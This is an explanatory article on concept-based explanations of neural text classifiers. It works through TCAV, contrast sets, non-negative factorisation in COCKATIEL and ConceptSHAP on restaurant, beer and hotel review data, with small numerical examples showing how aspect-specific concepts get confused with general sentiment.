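# Concept-based explanations of text classifiers: telling aspect-specific concepts from general sentiment

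## Text classifiers, concepts and the aspects of a review

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a restaurant review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained on labelled examples and give no reasons for their output. A concept-based explanation is meant to provide those reasons in terms a person would recognise, such as "good food" or "slow service". To produce one, researchers look for quantities inside the network that correlate with these concepts, then measure how much the output depends on them.

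Researchers often try these methods on reviews because customers rate separate aspects of a product (the food, the service) as well as the whole. But diners who liked the food usually liked the service too, so a quantity that rises with praise of the food may track overall satisfaction instead, even if it is labelled "good food".

### From a review to a label

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, a method for explaining text classifiers, write the classifier f as two functions in sequence:

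f(x) = c(h(x))

Here x is the review. The function h is the network up to a chosen layer. It splits the text into words or pieces of words, turns each piece into a vector, and combines these vectors layer by layer into one list of numbers, the review's activations. The function c is the rest of the network. It computes a score for each possible label from the activations, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

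Researchers choose where to cut the model. Jourdan and colleagues worked mainly with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model of the BERT family, which they trained further on reviews. They cut it close to the output, inside the small network that produces the label, and added a step there that replaces negative numbers with zero. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes the same division into a bottom and a top part for networks in general. Concept methods search the activations h(x) because c receives nothing else, so anything in the review that sways the label must be present there in some form.

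### What highlighted words leave open

An older kind of explanation highlights words. One method, occlusion, removes a word, runs the classifier again and measures how much the output changes. The words whose removal changes it most get the strongest colour.

*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) gives this example of a restaurant review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." If an explanation highlights "excellent", the classifier may have picked up praise of the food, praise of the decor, or just a favourable word, and the highlighting looks the same in all three cases. The problem is worse when a word's sentiment depends on the aspect. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) points out that "warm" in a beer review may be a complaint about the taste or a compliment about the colour. Some opinions also have no obvious word to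 highlight. "We waited 45 minutes for the bill" criticises the service without naming it or using a negative word.

Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, object to the related practice of having a model select one passage as the reason for its label. They argue that people justify a rating by weighing several aspects and that a single selection mixes those reasons together. Their model selects several passages and adds up what each contributes.

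### Concepts, their activations and their importance

A concept is a direction, component or unit in the classifier to which someone has assigned a human-understandable meaning. A unit is a single number in the activations. A direction is a weighted combination of them; a concept activation vector, for example, is a direction that separates texts containing a chosen idea from texts without it. A component is one of the parts into which a method breaks the activations down. Jourdan and colleagues approximate the activations of a text as a sum of r fixed patterns:

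h(x) ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + uᵣwᵣ, with every u ≥ 0

Each pattern w is a concept, and the number u in front of it is its concept activation, which measures how strongly the concept is present in that text. In practice, a concept counts as present when its activation is in the top 10% of its values across texts.

Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. Abraham and colleagues use it for a property of the dining experience, such as the quality of the food, while Antognini and Faltings use it for a run of consecutive words in the review. Neither definition refers to something inside the network, and it helps to keep "aspect" for what the review is about and "concept" for what a method finds in the classifier.

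Concept importance is how much the classifier's output depends on a concept, and an importance score means little unless the measure is stated. Jourdan and colleagues multiply the concept activations by random factors, feed the altered activations to c, and calculate how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each concept, alone or together with others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built a classifier that predicts the label from concept activations alone. They multiply a concept's average activation by the sum of the absolute values of its weights towards the labels. A concept with an average activation of 0.5 and weights of +2 towards "positive" and −2 towards "negative" would score 0.5 × 4 = 2. The two measures have different scales and may rank concepts differently.

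### Presence, use and meaning

Three questions about a concept are easy to confuse: whether it is present in the activations, whether the classifier uses it, and whether it means what its name suggests.

Researchers usually check whether a network's activations contain information about a property by training a probe, a small extra classifier, to predict the property from them. A successful probe shows little more than that the information is present. Lee and colleagues note that, because the probe is trained separately from the network, it may use a correlation that the network doesn't rely on. For example, a probe could accurately predict sentence length, a typical target, from the activations of a sentiment classifier whose output doesn't depend on length at all.

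To test whether a classifier uses a concept, we intervene on the concept's activation, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the output changes. The importance measure of Jourdan and colleagues is a test of this kind, and its result does not depend on what the concept is named.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what a concept means. Jourdan and colleagues named each concept by hand after looking at the words to which it responded most, and they concede that another person might read the same words differently. Naming therefore still relies on word highlighting, but for the concept's activation instead of the label. They also compared their concepts with human annotations of beer reviews by searching for the concept that best matched each aspect. But they didn't consider importance in that search, so a concept could match the aroma passages well and still hardly affect the label.

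The opposite failure also occurs, where a model uses its concepts but their names are wrong. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that predict concepts first and then derive the label from them by logical rules. Such models can get the labels right with concepts that don't match the human meanings at all.

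### Three kinds of concept

For a classifier of reviews, the question of meaning mostly comes down to which of three things a concept follows.

An **aspect-topic concept** is active when the review discusses an aspect, whether the writer praises or criticises it. An **aspect-sentiment concept** changes with the writer's opinion of one aspect but not with opinions of the others. A **general-sentiment concept** changes with how favourable the review is overall, regardless of which aspects the writer praises or criticises.

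For "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", ideal examples of each would respond as follows.

| Concept | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Food is under discussion | aspect-topic | active |
| Service is under discussion | aspect-topic | active, and just as active had the waiter been charming |
| Noise is under discussion | aspect-topic | inactive |
| Opinion of the food | aspect-sentiment | favourable |
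| Opinion of the service | aspect-sentiment | unfavourable |
| Opinion of the whole visit | general-sentiment | fairly favourable (the illustration has 4 stars out of 5) |

In this review, the opinions of the food and of the whole visit agree, so someone who saw only this review and a favourable response could call either concept "good food". The opinion of the service is easier to tell apart from the general one because the two disagree.

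Some methods, such as that of Jourdan and colleagues, don't allow negative activations. A single concept then can't represent praise as a positive number and criticism as a negative one, so "good service" and "bad service" have to be separate concepts. The three kinds of concept are also idealized, and a real concept may not fit neatly into one of them. For example, it might respond strongly to opinions on the food and weakly to everything else, in which case it is useful to measure how strongly it responds to each.

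The division between topic and opinion is older than this literature. McAuley and colleagues, writing in 2012, modelled the words of a review directly, with no neural classifier to explain. They gave each word one set of weights for the aspect it signals and another for the rating it signals on that aspect. In their model the probability that a sentence s discusses aspect k is proportional to

exp Σ (θ[k, w] + φ[k, v, w]), summed over the words w in s,

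where v is the reviewer's rating of aspect k. A noun like "carbonation" gets its weight mainly through θ, whatever the rating, much as an aspect-topic concept would respond. A word like "skunky" gets its weight through φ, which belongs to one aspect and one rating. They also considered a single set of sentiment weights for all aspects, the nearest thing in their model to general sentiment, and rejected it because each aspect has its own vocabulary of praise and complaint. They remark, too, that θ adds no expressive power, since φ alone could fit the data equally well. They kept the two apart for the sake of interpretability.

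### Three datasets with aspect labels

To find out which kind a concept is, one needs reviews with labels for the separate aspects. Three collections recur.

**Beer** comes from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users score each beer on appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall. McAuley and colleagues gathered 1,586,259 of these reviews. The scores don't show which sentences discuss each aspect, so they also had people label sentences. Crowdworkers did no better than chance. Two annotators hired for their knowledge of beer then labelled the same 1,000 reviews and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement). Later studies test on an annotated set of 994 reviews.

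The scores within a beer review tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.64 between pairs of ratings. The average is 0.29 for pub reviews from the same website, where price ratings are negatively correlated with those for food and service. *FR* (2022), a paper on selecting passages as reasons, describes the correlation in the beer reviews as an obstacle to learning from the original data. Some earlier studies used subsets chosen to weaken it.

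"Beer" can also refer to different tasks. In *EDUCE*, Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019) trained a model on 260,000 reviews to predict all five scores, so it could learn from the aspect ratings. Antognini and Faltings used 60,000 reviews, balanced between positive and negative, and only the overall score. Jourdan et al. and Sun et al. both trained RoBERTa to predict whether the overall score exceeds 3, but Jourdan et al. report 95.2% accuracy and Sun et al. report 88.2%. The choice of reviews may explain the difference. Results on "Beer" from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

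**CEBaB** consists of short restaurant reviews. Abraham and colleagues began with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and had crowdworkers rewrite them with one aspect changed, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise. Five people judged each aspect of a text as positive, negative or unknown, meaning that the text expresses no view on it, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. Reviewers leave out noise most often. By majority vote, it is unknown in 5,883 of the 9,541 texts with noise labels, compared with 2,605 of 14,065 for food. Predicting the exact number of stars is hard for models of this size, where the RoBERTa classifier of Sun and colleagues scored 68.2%.

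**Hotel** comes from TripAdvisor. Each review has an overall rating. In the original data, according to *ReviewQA* (2018), a review may also have ratings for up to seven aspects: value, rooms, location, cleanliness, check-in or front desk, service, and business service. Much of the later work uses only location, cleanliness and service, with a separate prediction task for each. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) includes human-marked passages for these tasks. One of its examples praises the service as excellent but warns that the rooms are not the cleanest. Mixed reviews like this can separate an aspect from overall sentiment. Sun and colleagues report 98.1% accuracy for RoBERTa on Hotel.

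The labels in these collections measure different things. The marked passages in Beer and Hotel show where a writer discusses an aspect, so comparing a concept with them tests for aspect-topic but not for aspect-sentiment. Star ratings show the writer's opinion, but a reviewer can rate a beer's palate without writing about it, which leaves the classifier no text from which to recover the rating. CEBaB's aspect labels come from people reading the text, so they are the closest of the three to what a classifier could infer. A missing rating in Hotel is weaker evidence that a review omits the aspect than CEBaB's "unknown" label, since the guest may have discussed the aspect without rating it.

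### A running example

An artificial population of reviews makes it possible to work out exactly what each kind of concept should do, because real reviews are too untidy for this. Each artificial review expresses one opinion on the food, F, and one on the service, S, each either +1 (favourable) or −1 (unfavourable). Overall sentiment is their average, (F + S)/2.

| Food F | Service S | Share of reviews | Overall sentiment |
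|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 10% | 0 |

The shares are invented, but they match the main feature of the Beer ratings, which is that opinions on different aspects usually agree. An ideal aspect-sentiment concept for food has activation F on every review, and an ideal general-sentiment concept has activation (F + S)/2. Aspect-topic concepts cannot distinguish between these reviews, because every review discusses both the food and the service.

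## Testing a chosen concept with concept activation vectors

An analyst who already has a concept in mind, such as praise of the food, can test for it directly instead of searching the activations for concepts. The usual method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced for image classifiers. The paper's standard example is testing whether a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

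### The procedure

The analyst first collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a contrast set without it, usually random photographs. The example set can be small; in one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. The network then computes the activations of both sets at a chosen layer.

Next, the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary in activation space is flat, and the CAV, v, is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

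The third step measures how the score for a label responds to a small step along v. If cₖ(h(x)) is the score for label k, computed from the activations h(x), the directional derivative is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [cₖ(h(x) + εv) − cₖ(h(x))] / ε = ∇cₖ(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇cₖ gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation. If S(x) is positive, moving the activations slightly in the direction of the concept raises the score for that input.

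The TCAV score is the share of inputs with label k for which S(x) is positive. If the derivative is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means the concept pushes the network towards the label, a score near 0 usually means it pushes the network away from it, and 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. The score counts only the sign of the derivative, so a tiny positive derivative contributes as much as a large one.

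Any two sets of inputs, even random ones, yield a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random sets, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. The concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras in one layer of an image network but failed this test.

The TCAV paper also checks its scores against a known answer. Networks learned to classify photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong. Testing the networks on photographs without captions then showed how far each had relied on the captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result. But a diner's opinion of the food is much harder to separate from the rest of a sentence than a caption is from a photograph.

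### Sentences instead of photographs

The formulas stay the same for text, but the analyst has to choose which vector represents a sentence, because a model like RoBERTa computes one for each word or piece of a word. The RoBERTa studies below use the vector of a marker at the start of the text. The rest of the classifier computes its scores from this vector.

That vector may not be the best place to detect a concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared several options on a much larger model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using F1, a score that penalises both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector. On three text collections, a single vector for the whole text scored 0.55, 0.58 and 0.35. Averaging over all the pieces of the text was worse (0.51, 0.52 and 0.28), and using only the most strongly activated pieces was best (0.64,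 0.70 and 0.45). Evidence for a concept thus seems to be concentrated in a few words and diluted by averaging. These scores don't show whether the model uses the concept.

Choosing the examples causes more trouble. Photographs of striped things vary in subject, colour and background, so most of their other differences from random photographs average out. Sentences that praise the food all mention food, express approval and read like reviews. Adding more examples cannot remove a property that every example shares, and only the contrast set can.

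### How the contrast set changes the meaning

Suppose the activations consist of three numbers: whether the text mentions food (1 or 0), its polarity (+1 for praise, −1 for criticism, 0 for neither) and whether it is written like a review (1 or 0). A review that praises the food then has activations (1, 1, 1). Suppose also that the classifier's score for "positive" is 2 × polarity, so the gradient is (0, 2, 0) for every input.

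To keep the arithmetic simple, we can compute each CAV by subtracting the mean of the contrast set from the mean of the concept examples. Researchers also use this shortcut. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite one report that it yields better vectors than a trained classifier and another that it is about 46 times faster.

| Contrast set for "praise of the food" | Mean of the contrast set | CAV | S(x) | TCAV score |
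|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Random reviews, half mentioning food and half favourable | (0.5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Criticism of the food | (1, −1, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Praise of the service | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

(Kim and colleagues scale v to length 1, which changes the size of S(x) but not its sign.)

This classifier ignores whether a text mentions food, but an analyst could call all four vectors "good food" because the concept examples are the same in every row. Food looks important in the first row only because polarity was mixed into the vector. Taking the contrast set from reviews removes the difference in style but not the difference in polarity. When the contrast set is criticism of the food, the vector captures only polarity, so praise of the service would activate it just as strongly. Only the comparison with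 praise of the service isolates the topic, and that vector's TCAV score is 0 because the topic has no effect.

None of the four is an aspect-sentiment concept. This activation space represents all polarity on a single axis, so no contrast set could produce a vector for opinions of the food alone. A real classifier might have separate directions for the two opinions, though it is less likely to form them when diners' opinions of different aspects usually agree.

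The effect also occurs in trained networks. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) applied TCAV to a classifier of skin lesions and found that the choice of contrast set can substantially change what a CAV means. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) compared vectors between pairs of handwritten digits in a small image network, using a variant of the CAV built from the boundary between two sets. The vector from 6 to 0 had little in common with the vector from 7 to 0.

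Kim and colleagues use this dependence. They call a vector between two chosen concepts a relative CAV and recommend it for fine distinctions, such as that between striped and dotted textures. The last two rows of the table are relative CAVs. Naming any CAV after both of its sets would be safer, as in "praise of the food rather than praise of the service".

### Positive adjectives against poems

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object to the linear boundary. A network trained to classify animals has to separate zebras from lions, but its training doesn't require a flat boundary with all striped animals on one side. A similar problem could arise with "strong opinion" in reviews. Furious and delighted reviews lie at opposite ends of a polarity axis with lukewarm ones in between, so no single cut along that axis separates strong opinions from weak ones.

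They therefore replace the vector with a region, which may have a curved boundary or several separate parts. Their score, TCAR, is the share of inputs with a given label whose activations fall inside the region. TCAR's correlation with the true share of inputs that contain the concept was 1.00 on images of digits, 0.99 on heartbeat recordings and 0.86 on photographs of birds. The correlations for TCAV were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52, respectively.

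But TCAV is meant to test whether the output depends on a concept, not how often the concept occurs. TCAR involves no derivative, so it doesn't test this dependence. If most favourable reviews mention food, a "food" region will have a high TCAR score for "positive" even in the three-number classifier above, which doesn't use the topic.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also tried their method on text, in what they call a toy experiment. They trained a small convolutional network to predict whether IMDB film reviews are positive or negative. They collected 90 sentences containing positive adjectives and 90 sentences from a collection of poems, which they checked for positive adjectives. A region fitted to the network's second-to-last layer correctly classified 87% of 60 new sentences, 30 of each kind. They concluded that the network represents positive adjectives.

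The contrast set makes this conclusion hard to accept. Lines of poetry differ from ordinary sentences in vocabulary, word order and subject, so a boundary between verse and prose might separate the two sets equally well. Even if polarity accounts for the whole result, the concept could be general approval, which a sentiment classifier has to represent anyway. Sentences with negative adjectives but otherwise identical wording would have been a better contrast. The experiment also tested only whether the classifier represents the concept, not whether it uses the concept to make predictions.

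### Sentiment in toxicity and abuse classifiers

The most careful text experiments concern abusive language. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) studied how a RoBERTa classifier uses sentiment. Its developers had trained it on more than 1.8 million online comments to recognise toxicity and several subtypes, such as insults and threats.

They generated examples instead of collecting them. They took 100 adjectives at each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and put each into the sentence "They are …". For each level they computed 100 vectors, each the average of the activations for 50 randomly chosen sentences, and measured the derivatives on 1,000 random tweets. As control concepts, they added profane words in the same sentence, which should score high, and random tweets, which should not.

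| Concept | TCAV score for "toxicity" | TCAV score for "insult" |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative adjectives | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Negative adjectives | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Neutral, positive or very positive adjectives | 0 | 0 |
| Profane words (control) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Random tweets (control) | 0 | 0 |

This design has no contrast set. The vectors are plain averages, so they contain everything the sentences share, including the wording "They are …". The neutral and positive adjectives serve as a control instead. They appear in the same sentence and score 0, so the wording cannot explain the high scores. The lack of a contrast set probably also explains why random tweets score 0 here instead of 0.5, because every plain average includes the typical activations of ordinary text, and a step in that direction is likely to lower a toxicity score.

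To check the classifier's behaviour, Nejadgholi and colleagues appended the sentences to random tweets. Very negative sentences raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, and negative ones by 0.12. Sentences at the other three sentiment levels raised it by 0.01 at most.

They also mixed the very negative and very positive sentences into one concept. Appending these sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11, almost as much as the negative ones did, but the TCAV score was 0.01. They read this as evidence that TCAV distinguishes coherent concepts from incoherent ones. A simpler explanation is that averaging opposite polarities cancels them out. In the three-number example, a set with equal amounts of praise and criticism of the food has its mean at (1, 0, 1), with no polarity left. An analyst who wants an aspect-topic vector could mix polarities deliberately.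 But because of this cancellation, a low TCAV score for a mixed set does not show that its members have no effect.

The last part of the study replaced "They" with the names of social groups. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, scores stayed high even with positive adjectives, so a sentence like "Black people are wonderful" pushes the classifier towards "toxic". For disabled people, even very negative adjectives had no effect. A researcher who had tested group names only with negative adjectives would have attributed the high scores to sentiment, even though the names of some groups were enough to produce high scores on their own.

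In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues compared three RoBERTa abuse classifiers, Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval, each named after its training data. The concept they tested was describing a protected group in words of anger or disgust. This time they trained linear classifiers, each separating 50 concept sentences from 200 random tweets. Alongside the usual score, they reported a magnitude score, which is the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the number of inputs.

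The comparison used 280 test sentences containing the concept. Half are hateful and half condemn hate, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." The over-reliance measure is 1 minus the classifier's accuracy on these sentences, averaged over all decision thresholds. A classifier that gave every sentence the same label would score 0.50.

| Classifier | TCAV score (random concepts) | Magnitude score (random concepts) | Over-reliance |
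|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) | 0.41 |
| Jigsaw | 1 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.40 |
| TweetEval | 1 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) | 0.50 |

TweetEval has by far the largest magnitude score and the worst result on the test sentences. The ordinary TCAV score does not distinguish it from Jigsaw.

The magnitude scores matched the test results less closely in the second experiment, which used "They are …" with words for disgust, anger, sadness and fear, and new test sentences for each emotion. TweetEval, the worst classifier, again had the highest magnitude scores. But for anger, Civil Comments did about as badly as TweetEval on the test sentences (0.35 and 0.36), although its magnitude score was much lower (0.02 compared with 0.17). Jigsaw did better than Civil Comments on the test sentences for all four emotions, but its magnitude scores were higher when they should have been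 lower.

The contrast set is a weakness here too. "[Group] are disgusting" differs from a random tweet in its emotion, its mention of a group and its short, tidy form. The random concepts in the significance test consist of tweets, so they don't control for sentence form. Using neutral words in the same sentence, as in the 2022 study, would have controlled for it.

### Variation between random sets

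Two analysts with the same concept examples will get different vectors when the contrast set is a random sample. Wenkmann and Garreau note that the TCAV score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables, text and combined data.

The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way. Wenkmann and Garreau trace this to inputs whose derivative is zero, and *α-TCAV* (2026) contains the same warning. In the comparison of food praise with service praise, for example, the average polarity of the two sets will never match exactly in real samples, so the vector will be (1, δ, 0), where δ is a small positive or negative number. The derivative is then 2δ for every input, so the TCAV score is 1 if δ is positive and 0 if it is negative, however small δ is. Larger samples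 shrink δ, but its sign still depends on chance.

The random concepts in the 2023 study of abuse classifiers behaved much like this. Their scores averaged 0.5 to 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin toss scored as 0 or 1.

Averaging the score over s independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s. For a concept with little effect, several runs are therefore more useful than one run with a huge contrast set. The random scores average out to 0.5, and the t-test correctly discards the concept.

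However, the t-test does not detect a badly chosen contrast set. Praise of the food against random text scores 1 in every run, so it passes easily. The test also does not detect a flaw in the concept examples if they stay the same from run to run. Suppose the food examples have an average polarity of 1 and the service examples come from a pool that averages 0.95. With large enough samples, δ is close to 0.05 every time and the TCAV score is consistently 1, although the derivative is only 0.1, compared with 2 for the vector against random text. A magnitude score would show how small the effect is.

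### Overlap between the vectors of related concepts

Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. Nicolson and colleagues call one concept's CAV entangled with a second concept if inputs that contain the second concept score higher along that CAV than inputs that don't. The first concept's TCAV score then includes some of the second concept's effect.

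If the contrast set is random text, "good food" and "good service" are entangled in the three-number example. Their vectors, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Multiplying the "good food" vector by the activations of a text gives its concept activation, which is 2 for praise of the service ("the waiter was lovely") and 1 for criticism of the food ("the soup was awful").

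Similar overlap appears in real networks when concepts occur together. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), a study of face photographs, found very similar CAVs for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open". Goldberg and colleagues also describe overlapping signals for correlated concepts as a known weakness of concept vectors.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any TCAV score, and computing CAVs at several layers, because vectors for the same concept can affect the output differently at different layers. For reviews, the comparison could include a polarity vector made from praise and criticism of many aspects. If a "good food" vector nearly coincides with the polarity vector, it represents general sentiment.

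Some researchers go further and force the vectors apart. The method in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* trains all the CAVs together and adds a penalty

‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where the rows of C are the CAVs and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when every vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Its weight needs care, because too heavy a penalty produces vectors that are at right angles but no longer point towards their concepts.

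Wenkmann and Garreau describe an older correction that subtracts from one vector the part it shares with another. The result depends on which vector comes first. If we keep "good service" as (0, 1, 1) and subtract the shared part from "good food", we get (1, 0, 0), which has a TCAV score of 0. If we keep "good food" as (1, 1, 1) instead, "good service" becomes (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and both concepts score 1. The order therefore determines whether praise of the food seems to matter, although the classifier is the same and responds only to polarity.

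## Extracting concepts from a trained classifier without labels

TCAV can test only concepts for which an analyst has collected examples, but a classifier may rely on others that nobody thought of. Other methods therefore search the activations for recurring patterns, which the analyst interprets afterwards. These methods don't require a contrast set, but the choice of texts and the training objective affect what a concept means, much as a contrast set does in TCAV.

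### Factorising the activations of one class

COCKATIEL, the method of Jourdan and colleagues, begins with texts that the classifier puts in one class, such as "positive". The analyst uses whole reviews as excerpts or cuts them into sentences or clauses. Jourdan et al. advise against single words, whose meaning they consider too unfocused to explain anything.

The classifier computes p activations for each of the n excerpts. With one excerpt per row, these form a matrix A, which has no negative entries because of the added step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices, U (n rows, r columns) and W (p rows, r columns), chosen to minimise

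½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with every entry of U and W ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U contains the concept activations of one excerpt. The analyst sets r, the number of concepts.

Suppose a classifier has three activations, which respond to food words, service words and approval, and the positive class yields three excerpts.

| Excerpt | Activations (row of A) | Concept activations, r = 2 | Concept activation, r = 1 |
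|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was superb" | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| "Our waiter was charming" | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| "Superb soup, charming waiter" | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 |

With r = 2, the patterns (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) reproduce the activations exactly, and an analyst would probably call them "good food" and "good service". With r = 1, the best pattern is (1, 1, 1), which leaves an error of 2. This concept is active in all three excerpts and strongest in the one that praises two things, so it represents praise in general. Changing only the number of concepts can therefore change whether the analyst finds opinions on aspects or overall sentiment.

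Taking excerpts from one class also fixes the predicted sentiment. Most sentences in a favourable review will be neutral or approving, so a concept that responds to any remark on the service would have nearly the same activations as one that responds only to praise of it. The factorisation can separate food from service, but it gives little basis for deciding whether "good service" is an aspect-topic or an aspect-sentiment concept. The negative class is factorised separately, and the method does not link a "bad service" concept found there to "good service".

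### Importance and highlighted words

COCKATIEL ranks concepts by the importance measure from the first section, which multiplies their activations by random factors. With these factors, M, between 0 and 1, the output is Y = c((U ⊙ M)Wᵀ), where c is the rest of the classifier and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The total Sobol index of concept i is

STᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

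The numerator is the variance that remains when every factor except Mᵢ is fixed, averaged over the values of the fixed factors. A concept that does not affect the classifier's output has an index of 0. The indices can add up to more than 1 because the effect of an interaction between two concepts counts towards both of their indices.

Suppose c uses only the third activation, approval. For "Superb soup, charming waiter", both patterns contain 1 unit of approval, so Y = M₁ + M₂ and each concept has an index of 0.5. "Good food" and "good service" would look equally important, even though this classifier ignores both food words and service words. If c also adds half of the food activation, then Y = 2M₁ + M₂ and the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. The index measures the importance of the whole pattern, including any part that the concept's name leaves out.

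The last step uses occlusion to find the words behind each concept. It keeps W fixed and measures how far each concept's activation falls, rather than how much the classifier's output changes. The published formula fits each concept to the classifier's activations separately, ignoring the other concepts. In the example, removing "charming waiter" changes the classifier's activations from (2, 2, 2) to (2, 0, 1). The activation of "good service" then falls from 1.2 to 0.2, and that of "good food" falls from 1.2 to 1.0. Praise of the waiter counts slightly towards the food concept because both concepts' patterns contain approval. The published illustrations colour each word by the concept it affects most, which hides this kind of overlap.

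### What COCKATIEL found in film reviews

Jourdan and colleagues applied the method, with 20 concepts per class, to a RoBERTa model that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They named the three most important concepts in each class:

| Class | Names of the top concepts |
|---|---|
| Positive | "the favorite movie"; "technically good/interesting movie"; a good comedy or family film |
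| Negative | "the worst movie"; "middling movie"; "boring/stupid movie" |

Four of the six concepts are verdicts on the whole film. "Technically good" comes closest to an aspect, and the comedy concept combines a genre with a favourable opinion. Acting, plot and music do not appear, even though film reviewers often discuss them. The lower-ranked concepts might correspond to such aspects, but Jourdan et al. report that the top three in each class account for most of the importance. This result is plausible for a classifier that only has to predict an overall verdict. IMDB has no aspect labels to check the concept names against.

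To test the ranking, they removed concepts one by one in order of importance and recorded how the classifier's score fell, then added concepts one by one and recorded how it rose. On ten sets of 10,000 reviews, the Sobol order did better than a random order in both tests and much better than the reverse order. These results show that the concepts affect the output, but the tests resemble the calculation behind the ranking, since both alter concept activations and pass them to c.

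Jourdan and colleagues also examined an LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word. They found one important concept per class, mostly positive language for one class and mostly negative language for the other. They attribute this to the LSTM handling the task more simply. However, they illustrate the LSTM with 5 concepts and RoBERTa with 20. A smaller r can merge distinct concepts into general praise, as the soup and waiter example shows, so part of the difference may come from the factorisation.

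### Recovering the prediction from the concepts

Factorisation approximates the activations, whether or not they affect the label. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) instead select concepts by how well the concepts preserve the prediction. Their method is usually called ConceptSHAP, after its importance score.

The input is a set of labelled reviews from all classes, split into overlapping parts. For IMDB each part is ten consecutive words. A concept is a direction vⱼ in activation space, and its concept activation for a part xₜ is the inner product h(xₜ) · vⱼ, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. A small network g then tries to rebuild the original activations from the concept activations, and c turns the rebuilt activations into a prediction. Yeh and colleagues define the completeness of a set of concepts as

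η = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance accuracy)

Training adjusts the directions and g together to maximize the probability of the correct label. One further term in the objective pulls each direction towards the parts nearest to it, so that those parts resemble each other, and another pushes different directions apart.

The contribution of one concept depends on which others are already in the set. Yeh et al. give an extreme example in which the output depends on whether an odd or even number of m concepts is present. Any m − 1 of them predict no better than chance, and the last one raises completeness from 0 to 1. They therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The credit for concept i is

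sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

summed over all sets S of the other concepts. In other words, the concepts join the set one at a time, and sᵢ is the average gain when i joins, over all possible orders. If concept 1 alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept 2 alone has 0.5 and both together have 0.9, concept 1 adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Its credit is 0.5, and concept 2 gets the remaining 0.4.

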